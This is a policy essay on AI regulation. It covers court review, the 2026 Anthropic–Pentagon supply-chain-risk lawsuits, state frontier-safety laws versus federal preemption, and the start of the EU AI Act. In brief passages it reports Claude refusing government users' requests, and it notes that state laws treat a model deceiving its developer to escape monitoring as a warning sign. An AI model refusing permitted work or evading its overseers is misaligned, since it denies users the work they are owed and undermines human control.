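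The major questions doctrine makes old statutes even harder to use. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of vast economic and political significance. That January, the Court had blocked a federal rule requiring larger employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested for Covid. The rule would have covered about 84 million people.

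Requiring a licence to train frontier models probably raises a major question, while requiring some fifteen AI developers to file reports probably doesn't. An agency that tried to create such a licence under the Defense Production Act would therefore very likely lose in court. Most rules between these two are hard to classify, because the Supreme Court has never said how large a rule's effects must be to raise a major question. As AI becomes a bigger part of the economy, more rules about it will look major.

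The doctrine has a good justification. Buchanan and Tullock's model suggests that decisions that could harm people most should need the widest agreement, and an agency that reads a licensing scheme into a seventy-year-old law avoids seeking any. But the doctrine assumes that Congress can act when it wants to, and until Congress legislates on frontier safety, agencies have only old laws to work with.

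### How lawsuits slow regulation

Filing a lawsuit doesn't suspend a rule. Unless a court ordered otherwise, developers would have to start reporting while the case went on. The cost of the wait is mostly uncertainty, since a developer may hesitate to build a reporting team for a rule that could disappear in a year. (Some of the pending AI bills would make courts decide such cases faster.)

Opponents sue over most of the biggest rules. In *Ossification's demise*, Johnson found that they challenged 75% of the "economically significant" rules that the EPA finished between 2001 and 2005, which made up fewer than 1% of its rules. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese had found much lower rates, 26% for EPA rules in general and 35% for significant ones. A first federal rule on frontier models would probably be closer to the economically significant rules Johnson studied, if only because of the money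 at stake.

In most of the studies that Johnson cites, courts struck down 30% to 40% of the rules that opponents challenged. He puts the share of the most expensive rules that are challenged at 75%. Together, these figures would mean that about a quarter of the most expensive rules lose in court, although the figures come from different sets of cases.

An agency that loses in court doesn't always lose its rule. The court may leave the rule in force while the agency repairs its explanation. William Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) followed rules that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many such cases, had sent back for poor reasoning between 1985 and 1995. In about four-fifths of the cases, the agencies eventually achieved most of what they wanted. That is reassuring, but less so for a rule on AI if the agency needs three years to get there.

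### When a court suspends a rule

A stay is a court order that suspends a rule until the case ends. Before granting one, judges usually consider how likely the challenger is to win, whether the rule would harm the challenger in ways a later victory couldn't repair, and how a stay would affect everyone else.

Two EPA rules on power plants show how much depends on whether a court suspends a rule while it is being challenged. No court suspended the first, which limited mercury emissions. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in June 2015 that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate, most plants had already paid to comply. Eight months later, the Court suspended the second rule, the Clean Power Plan for carbon dioxide, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful. The plan never took effect, and in 2022 the Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the EPA had lacked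 the power to issue it.

The second stay seems to have done little harm. The power industry reached the plan's 2030 target for carbon dioxide around 2019 without the plan in force, largely because gas and renewable power had become cheap. A stay of the reporting duty could easily do more harm, because no market trend makes developers tell the government about dangerous test results. But a developer can't take back a secret once it has filed the report, so its claim of irreparable harm would be serious. A judge could suspend only the requirement to disclose the secret.

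### The work agencies do to avoid losing

Agencies also lose time before anyone sues, because they expect a lawsuit. They commission extra studies, answer trivial comments at length, and may choose not to regulate at all.

The best-known evidence is about NHTSA. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe how the agency began in the late 1960s by writing ambitious standards for new cars, then largely switched to ordering recalls in the mid-1970s. They put much of the blame on the courts. In 1972 an appeals court agreed that NHTSA could demand technology that carmakers hadn't yet perfected, but blocked an early version of the airbag rule because it described the crash-test dummy too vaguely for carmakers to get consistent results. Recalls were much easier to defend because NHTSA only had to show that a part was breaking, and courts nearly always took its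 side.

Mashaw and Harfst thought replacing standards with recalls was bad for safety, since a recall fixes a defect in cars that people already drive, while a standard can make every future car safer. But the courts weren't the only cause of the change. In 1974 Congress gave NHTSA stronger recall powers and, after complaints from drivers, banned it from requiring a device that kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Those actions by Congress might have led NHTSA to prefer recalls even if it had won every court case.

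The judges also had good reason to object to some of the rules. In 1978 another court set aside parts of a standard that had led truck makers to install antilock brakes. Some of the brakes had failed on the road, and the court held that NHTSA had to test whether the rule made trucks safer or more dangerous. NHTSA seems to have rushed the standard, and the court caught the mistake three years after the standard took effect.

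A rule about dangerous AI capabilities would have the crash-dummy problem, because two competent teams can get different results from the same model, depending on how they prompt it and which tools they let it use. Commerce would need a test precise enough to survive in court, and newer models might have made the test obsolete by the time it was ready. If Commerce gave up on a test and waited for incidents, as NHTSA did with recalls, it could make a developer repair a model hosted on the developer's own servers, but it couldn't do much about a model whose files people had already downloaded.

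How often review improves rules is harder to measure, because no one has an independent list of the bad ones. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein found that judges appointed by Republican presidents were more willing to strike down liberal agency decisions, and that judges appointed by Democrats were more willing to strike down conservative ones. Judges therefore strike down some decisions because they disagree with them, rather than because the agency made an error.

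### Suing an agency for doing nothing

Courts can also order an agency to act faster, but they rarely do. The Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that a court can compel only a specific action that the law requires. A biosecurity charity could sue the Commerce Department if a statute said the department "shall" publish reporting thresholds and it never did, but not for doing too little about AI in general. Even then, if the statute set no deadline, the court would consider the agency's other priorities and the danger to health in deciding whether the delay was unreasonable.

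In 1993 a union and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked OSHA to tighten its limit on workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer. OSHA agreed that the limit was too high and promised a proposal, then kept postponing it. A court refused to intervene in 1998. In December 2002 the same court decided that the delay had gone on too long and ordered OSHA to act. OSHA issued the new limit in February 2006, more than twelve years after the request.

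A lawsuit over an agency's delay is much stronger if the statute sets a deadline. In *The Law of "Not Now"*, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule defend an agency's right to put off a decision for lack of money or information, but make an exception for missed deadlines, according to Law & Liberty's *Regulate Now, Obey the Law Later*. Agencies rarely fight suits over deadlines and may even welcome them, because a court order gives them an excuse to issue a rule that some members of Congress dislike. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, counted 71 settlements of such suits between 2009 and 2012 and calls the practice "sue and settle". In its view, advocacy groups and friendly officials use it to set policy in private. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office reviewed EPA settlements of this kind and found that they set dates for decisions but not what the EPA would decide, which makes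 the Chamber's complaint less convincing.

The law on who may sue is another reason judicial review protects companies from bad rules more than it protects the public from the absence of good ones. A developer can easily show that a rule costs it money. But federal courts generally turn away people whose injury is speculative or no different from the public's, as it would be for someone who fears an AI-assisted pandemic.

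### The Pentagon's two labels for Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits tested how judicial review handles a sudden government decision about AI. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon began insisting that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't safe for such work.

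On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. According to the Northern District of California, he would otherwise either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the Pentagon to apply the label, and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that made army uniforms from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

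On March 3, Hegseth formally issued two labels under separate statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) deals with the label issued under a broader law from 2018.

| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
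| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must the Secretary find that milder measures aren't reasonably available? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the company get a hearing first? | The statute doesn't require it | Yes, unless national security is urgent |
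| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit only |
| Relief before the final ruling | Injunction on March 26 | Refused on April 8 |
| Judgment | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the government |
| Days from label to judgment | 177 | 206 |

### The ruling in San Francisco

Twenty-seven days after the announcements, Judge Rita Lin blocked the label under the older law, the President's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but considered whether it could go so much further than dropping one.

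Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. In a memo, the Pentagon had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It had accepted the same restrictions for two years while praising Claude and granting Anthropic a top-secret clearance. The day after the formal label, a senior official emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage American weapons.

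Lin also found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic a fair hearing, which is the clearest example of an error caused by haste. In the four-page memo justifying the label, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to undisputed evidence, Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and Anthropic can't see what Pentagon staff type. Lin thought the company could have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked it first.

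Defending the memo in court, the government dropped this central claim. It argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden flaws, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this way than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company. Lin held that the label was arbitrary and that Anthropic didn't fit the statute's definition of a risk.

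### The ruling in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the label applied under the 2018 law, but it agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies during a war.

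On September 25 Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao ruled for the government. Their main argument concerned the words "otherwise manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes them as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude.

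The D.C. Circuit also read some of the facts differently from Lin. Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. Lin noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where some of the refusals occurred, was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. The D.C. Circuit thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed, but Lin pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that he had no objection to that use.

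The majority fairly answered the point that Anthropic can't change a deployed model by noting that the Pentagon will want newer versions, and Anthropic decides how to train those. The judges held that any mistake in not giving Anthropic a hearing was harmless, because the Pentagon had sent the company its supporting documents on March 19, the company had replied, and Hegseth had turned it down on June 3. They rejected the free speech claim because they believed the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

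Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" beside sabotage and malicious code, so she thought the word meant deceptive acts intended to cause harm, and a company that openly states its terms isn't deceiving anyone. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, an industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares this worry. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

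The two rulings don't formally conflict. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about whether the same dispute was about speech. Party explains only part of the split. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin, but a Republican president also appointed Henderson.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case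 Next?*, 2026). In San Francisco, the government had appealed against the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### How much the courts protected

Judicial review stopped the broadest measures, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. The government had imposed them without a hearing and with hardly any written justification, and Lin blocked them less than a month later. In that time, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor for a government project. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 without the injunction.

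The courts did much less about the label under the 2018 law. In early March the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. That period ended about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled, so even a ruling against the label would have come too late to prevent the removal. The case took six and a half months, which is fast for a lawsuit but longer than some of the doubling times METR has measured.

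The harmless-error ruling may matter more for later cases. A hearing before a decision can change an official's mind. Anthropic got its hearing afterward, from a Secretary who had already told the public that his decision was final. If courts usually accept a later hearing in place of a missing one, an agency has little reason to listen to a company's inconvenient objections before it decides.

Courts have reason to be careful here, because judges can't easily tell whether an AI model will fail in combat, and a wrong guess could get people killed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that invoking national security shouldn't end judicial review, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that uncertainty by buying from another supplier, which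 Lin's ruling would have allowed.

The government's argument is also hard to limit to one company. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of every other frontier model, and every developer decides what its next version will refuse. On the majority's reading, a Secretary could probably apply the label to any developer after a contract dispute if he wrote a plausible memo.

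This matters for AI safety bills because some would give officials similar powers. A court reviewing an emergency order under the SAFE AI Act, for example, would start from the Act's wording. If Congress defined the danger as loosely as "otherwise manipulate", a developer might lose even if it had posed no serious danger. If the definition required evidence, such as a test result that an outside laboratory had repeated, judges could check that evidence within days. Congress can also rule out most review in advance, as it has for export-control orders like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026.

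## Federalism: state laws and federal preemption

In 2026, while Congress debated frontier safety bills, the only American safety law that bound frontier developers was a state law, California's SB 53. California could pass it without federal permission because the Constitution leaves states a general power to protect their residents. Under the doctrine of preemption, however, a valid federal law displaces any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate some subjects at all.

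Dividing power this way tends to bring the first rule sooner and a uniform national rule later. A proposal that fails in Congress can still pass in California or New York. Once several states have laws, though, the sponsors of any national bill must decide what happens to them, and people who like their own state's law may oppose the bill. Representative Trahan faced this problem in June 2026, when progressives in her home state, Massachusetts, attacked her draft for freezing state AI rules (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)).

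State laws can also lead Congress to act sooner, because they give companies a reason to want a federal law. The lawyer Donald Elliott and two co-authors argued in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) that carmakers accepted national pollution limits in the 1960s largely because they feared a different limit in every state. AI developers who would prefer no rules may likewise prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones.

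### Fifty laboratories

The best-known argument for letting states go first comes from a case about ice. In 1925 Oklahoma began to require a licence to sell it, and officials could refuse one if existing companies already met demand. The New State Ice Company sued a newcomer who had started up without a licence. The Supreme Court sided with the newcomer in 1932, but Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He wrote that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". If the policy works, other states can adopt it. If it fails, only Oklahomans pay too much for ice. (Since the law let an established company keep out a competitor, it was also a fair example of capture.)

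Susan Rose-Ackerman doubted that states would run enough policy experiments. In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), she pointed out that a politician who tries something new takes the blame if it fails, while politicians elsewhere can copy a success at no risk. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to wait for others to go first.

In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), Steven Callander and Bård Harstad model states that choose both whether to try a new policy and which one to try. The states would learn most by trying similar policies, because each could then use the others' results. But a state can discourage its neighbours from waiting for its results by choosing a policy that wouldn't suit them, so states left alone choose policies that are too different. Callander and Harstad suggest that the central government let states experiment first and then impose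 a single policy. This gives states that want their own policy adopted nationally a reason to try one that others could accept.

Brandeis's picture of states as laboratories fits AI badly. A developer sells the same model in every state, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. A large state can therefore set policy for people who can't vote there. This also makes it hard to tell whether a state's law works, because there is no unaffected state to compare it with. The disasters these laws are meant to prevent are also rare, so if nobody makes a pathogen with an AI model's help in 2027, Californians still won't know whether SB 53 was part of the reason.

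### New York moves towards California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the version it passed would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and did not sign the bill until December, after California had enacted SB 53.

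*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, lists how the New York bill changed between its first and final versions. The final version dropped outside evaluations, whistleblower protections, and the ban on risky releases. The sponsors also replaced a threshold based on training cost with California's, which is based on the developer's revenue. The maximum fine for a repeat violation fell from $30 million to $3 million.

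New York did keep a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's files that leads to someone's death. Developers will have 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the state's public records law won't apply to these reports. That secrecy may hide weaknesses from attackers, but it also prevents other states from finding out whether the law works.

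Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which KPMG (2026) describes as based on the New York and California laws. The table compares the three state laws with the draft federal bill that Trahan and Representative Obernolte published in June 2026. The table relies mainly on CSIS and on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | June 2026 federal draft |
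|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 | Never enacted |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, every six months |
| Regular filings about who owns the developer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
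| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |

(CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline as 15 days; the 72 hours in the table comes from the Future of Privacy Forum.)

### Learning or copying

Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguish learning from imitation in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008). A government learns when it looks at a policy's effects elsewhere, and imitates when it mostly cares who adopted the policy. They studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities and found both, and imitation was more common among smaller cities.

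New York can't have learned from the effects of California's SB 53, because Hochul signed the RAISE Act before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). Illinois legislators passed their bill about five months later, but California won't publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027.

New York's lawmakers learned from other people's arguments. An early version of the RAISE Act covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. CSIS suspects the sponsors realized that other techniques might produce equally dangerous small models. They dropped the reference to distillation, but the final law has nothing better for small models.

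CSIS suggests that the state bills may have converged through a "lock-in effect", in which other legislators moved towards SB 53 once California had settled on a less controversial version. It also found that many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on frontier rules in both the states and Europe. The strictest proposals failed, while those closest to existing industry practice passed. So the states have mainly tested which rules developers will accept, rather than which ones prevent harm. That looks a little like regulatory capture on a national scale. The companies may have had good objections to some of the stricter duties, but New York dropped its ban on risky releases before anyone had seen how such a ban worked in practice.

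The copying also makes it more likely that every state's law misses the same danger. Suppose one law has a 30% chance of missing some danger, and another, written independently, has a 50% chance. Both miss it only 15% of the time. If the second state copies the first state's law instead, both miss it 30% of the time, and the second law adds no protection against that danger. All three states define a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 training operations, which comes from President Biden's 2023 order, so all three definitions would miss a dangerous model trained with fewer.

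The audits in Illinois are a more useful experiment. If auditors there find serious problems that developers' published frameworks hide, other states will have some evidence to learn from. But learning from an audit requires officials who can understand it. New York's AI office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in mid-November, about six weeks before the RAISE Act was due to take effect (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

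### The Colorado law that never started

Colorado tried something more ambitious, and its experience supports Rose-Ackerman's point about the risks of going first. The state's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat, rather than with frontier models. It placed duties on both the developers of these systems and the businesses that used them. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024 and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

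They couldn't agree on how, so in August 2025 they postponed it to June 30, 2026 (Tech Times, *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30*, 2026). In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the Act. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that on May 14 the state repealed the Act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law focuses more on what AI systems do to people and less on the technology itself, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was on hold because of xAI's case, so even the new date is uncertain in practice.

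The first duties will therefore take effect more than two and a half years after the governor's signature. Some of that time allowed real scrutiny. The attorney general published draft rules, took comments in September, revised the draft and held a hearing in October. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, which wanted further changes, acknowledged that some of the revisions answered its objections (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). But the state had spent most of the wait on the statute, and the Chamber complained that businesses would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. It asked for twelve more months.

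It is hard to say whether the repeal corrected a mistake or gave in to the companies. Nobody applied the original Act, so there is no record of what it cost Colorado employers or how many unfair rejections it prevented. Other politicians could see how much trouble it caused, though. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, while Colorado's legislators were arguing over their own law.

Federal officials also had trouble keeping up with changes in state law. In July 2026 the Trump administration singled out the Colorado Act in a proposal aimed at state AI laws, though the state had repealed the act two months earlier (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

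### Floors and ceilings

A federal law can allow stricter state laws or block them. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, like the minimum wage. A federal ceiling sets a standard that states may not exceed. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. A moratorium on state AI laws is a ceiling that blocks state rules without setting a federal one.

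Under a federal ceiling, states can't use stricter laws to make up for a federal rule that is wrong, and mortgage lending shows how this can matter. By the early 2000s, many states had laws against predatory home loans. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks decided that most of these laws no longer applied to those banks. The banks' fees funded the regulator, and the banks could switch to a state charter if they didn't like its decisions. Lei Ding and colleagues found in *The Preemption Effect* (2012) that some of these banks' mortgages became riskier in states with strict laws after those laws stopped applying. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress made it harder for the regulator to override state law.

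The regulator was either captured or mistaken, and outsiders can't easily tell which. A federal ceiling on state rules is dangerous in both cases. For AI, the ceiling could last a long time, because loosening it would require another coalition in Congress.

But floors also have a serious drawback. If developers follow the strictest state's law everywhere, one bad state law is enough to hurt the whole country. President Trump raised this worry when he warned that "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". If each of the fifty states independently had a 5% chance of passing an AI law that did more harm than good, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92%.

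The danger is smaller than the calculation suggests, partly because a developer can stop selling in a small state with an unreasonable law, though it could hardly abandon California. States have also been copying each other's milder laws, so they are more likely to all leave out the same thing than to have one state demand too much. That could change quickly after a serious incident, and Hochul has already suggested that New York might require a "kill switch".

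Congress reached a compromise on car emissions in 1967, when it barred states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California apply for an exemption. Ten years later it allowed other states to adopt California's standards. Carmakers then faced at most two sets of standards, and California could test stricter rules. But the compromise depends on continued federal support, and in 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled several of California's exemptions.

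### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. They put the moratorium into a budget bill, which the minority party can't filibuster. It would have covered most laws that restricted AI models or systems, not just those on frontier safety. Negotiators cut it to five years and tied it to federal money, but the deal failed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

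The lopsided vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Some senators would have accepted a shorter pause, or one that exempted laws on child safety, and many voted against the moratorium once it was clearly going to lose. That November, Republican leaders looked for another bill to attach it to (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed.

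On December 11, 2025, President Trump turned to an executive order. A president can't cancel a state law by himself, so the order relied on indirect pressure, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list the state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband grants from the states that had them.
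- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrode state ones.

Each of these has legal problems. The task force could argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all of California's pork comes from elsewhere. The threat to withhold grants has more precedent behind it. In 1987 the Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed drinking before 21. However, the pressure can't amount to coercion, and the condition has to relate to the purpose of the money. A court might doubt that New York's incident-reporting rules are related to broadband funding.

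The order didn't stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act later that month, or Illinois from passing its law the following year. It may have had more influence in Colorado, whose Act it criticised by name, but the governor and many businesses there already wanted changes by then.

The draft from Obernolte and Trahan took a different approach in June 2026. It would have overridden state laws that "specifically" regulate the development of AI models for three years, but would have left states free to regulate how people use or sell AI. Its sponsors argued that the dangers of AI "don't stop at state lines" (Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. Roll Call noted that the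 text drew no distinction between federalising a law and preempting it. (The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that those laws would survive, but that is hard to square with what Trahan's office published.)

In some ways the federal duties were stronger than the states'. The draft would have covered some near misses, whereas state laws mostly count an event as a critical safety incident only after it causes harm. The draft also required licensed auditors. But it left out one warning sign that the states include, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Under a federal ceiling, the states couldn't have required developers to cover this sign until the preemption expired. If the time horizons METR measures for AI models doubled every seven months, they would grow about 35-fold in three years.

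The draft had borrowed much of its content from the states, as Callander and Harstad would recommend. But they want the central government to wait for the states' results, and in June 2026 SB 53 had been in force for only five months. The draft might also have left a gap in protection, because developers would have had up to a year after enactment to hire their first auditor. Unless preemption was delayed too, Illinois would have lost its audits before the federal ones began.

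When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they narrowed its preemption clause, and Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill (Capitol Releases). ARI still objected to overriding state safeguards and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws.

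### What fifty rulebooks would cost

The practical argument for a ceiling is that complying with many different laws is expensive, especially for small companies. There are no good figures on this cost for frontier AI. The Chamber of Commerce complained that even Colorado had never estimated what its rules would cost businesses.

The nearest estimate is for privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that if all fifty states passed their own privacy laws, businesses would pay between $98 billion and $112 billion a year to comply with other states' laws. Small businesses would pay about a fifth of that. The true figure would depend on how much of the work for one state could be reused in another, but even a tenth of the estimate would be a good reason to want a national law.

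Frontier safety laws affect far fewer companies. In California, New York and Illinois, most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller developers that can afford to train a frontier model must also report incidents and publish basic information about the model. A startup that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under these laws.

Large developers can reuse most of their work. The same published safety framework could satisfy the laws of California, New York and Illinois with minor changes, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline as well. The extra work is mainly the filings for New York and Illinois and the audits for Illinois.

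To take a deliberately high, invented figure, suppose each state's law forced a developer to hire five more people at $400,000 each. Three states would cost it $6 million a year, or 1.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold. Fifty states would cost $100 million, which is 20% of that company's revenue but only 0.5% for one that earns $20 billion. So the argument is weak against the laws states have actually passed, but it could become strong for smaller frontier developers if many more states passed laws that had little in common.

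The case against state laws is stronger for those on the use of AI. Colorado's rules could apply to an ordinary bank or employer that buys software to sort applications, and Connecticut now requires employers to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs. A business that operates in twenty states might need a lawyer to keep track of such rules. Yet the June draft would have left most of these laws in place and overridden the frontier safety laws, whose costs are easiest for each company to bear. One reason to divide the subject this way is that a developer trains a model once for the whole country, while an employer uses it in a particular place. But that reason concerns who should regulate development, and the division would do little for the small businesses that politicians usually mention when they call for one national rule.

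A national regulator would have other advantages. Its officials could see classified intelligence about weapons, which a state office with a handful of employees can't, and it would give developers one number to call in an emergency. Congress could provide both while setting minimum federal standards that states could exceed. In the meantime, from January 1, 2027, a developer whose model causes a serious incident will usually have 72 hours to report it to New York and 15 days to report it to California, but no federal safety statute will require it to tell the federal government.

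## Phase-in periods and technical standards in the EU AI Act

The European Union already has the incident-reporting duty that American federal law lacks. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a regulator inside the European Commission. Many of the Act's other duties won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, although it became law in 2024. Most of this delay comes after the Act's passage, because legislators gave companies time to comply and left experts to write much of the technical detail.

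### What the long negotiation added

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from national governments, then had to agree on the text.

The proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. A model that can rank applicants, write code and explain virology doesn't fit neatly into rules organized by use. The Council and Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

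The Council had begun work on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Its position, adopted six days later, left the Commission to decide afterwards how the high-risk duties should apply to such systems. In June 2023, Parliament went further and proposed duties for the developers of the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and suggested codes of conduct instead. The December compromise set two levels of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, must also test for severe dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

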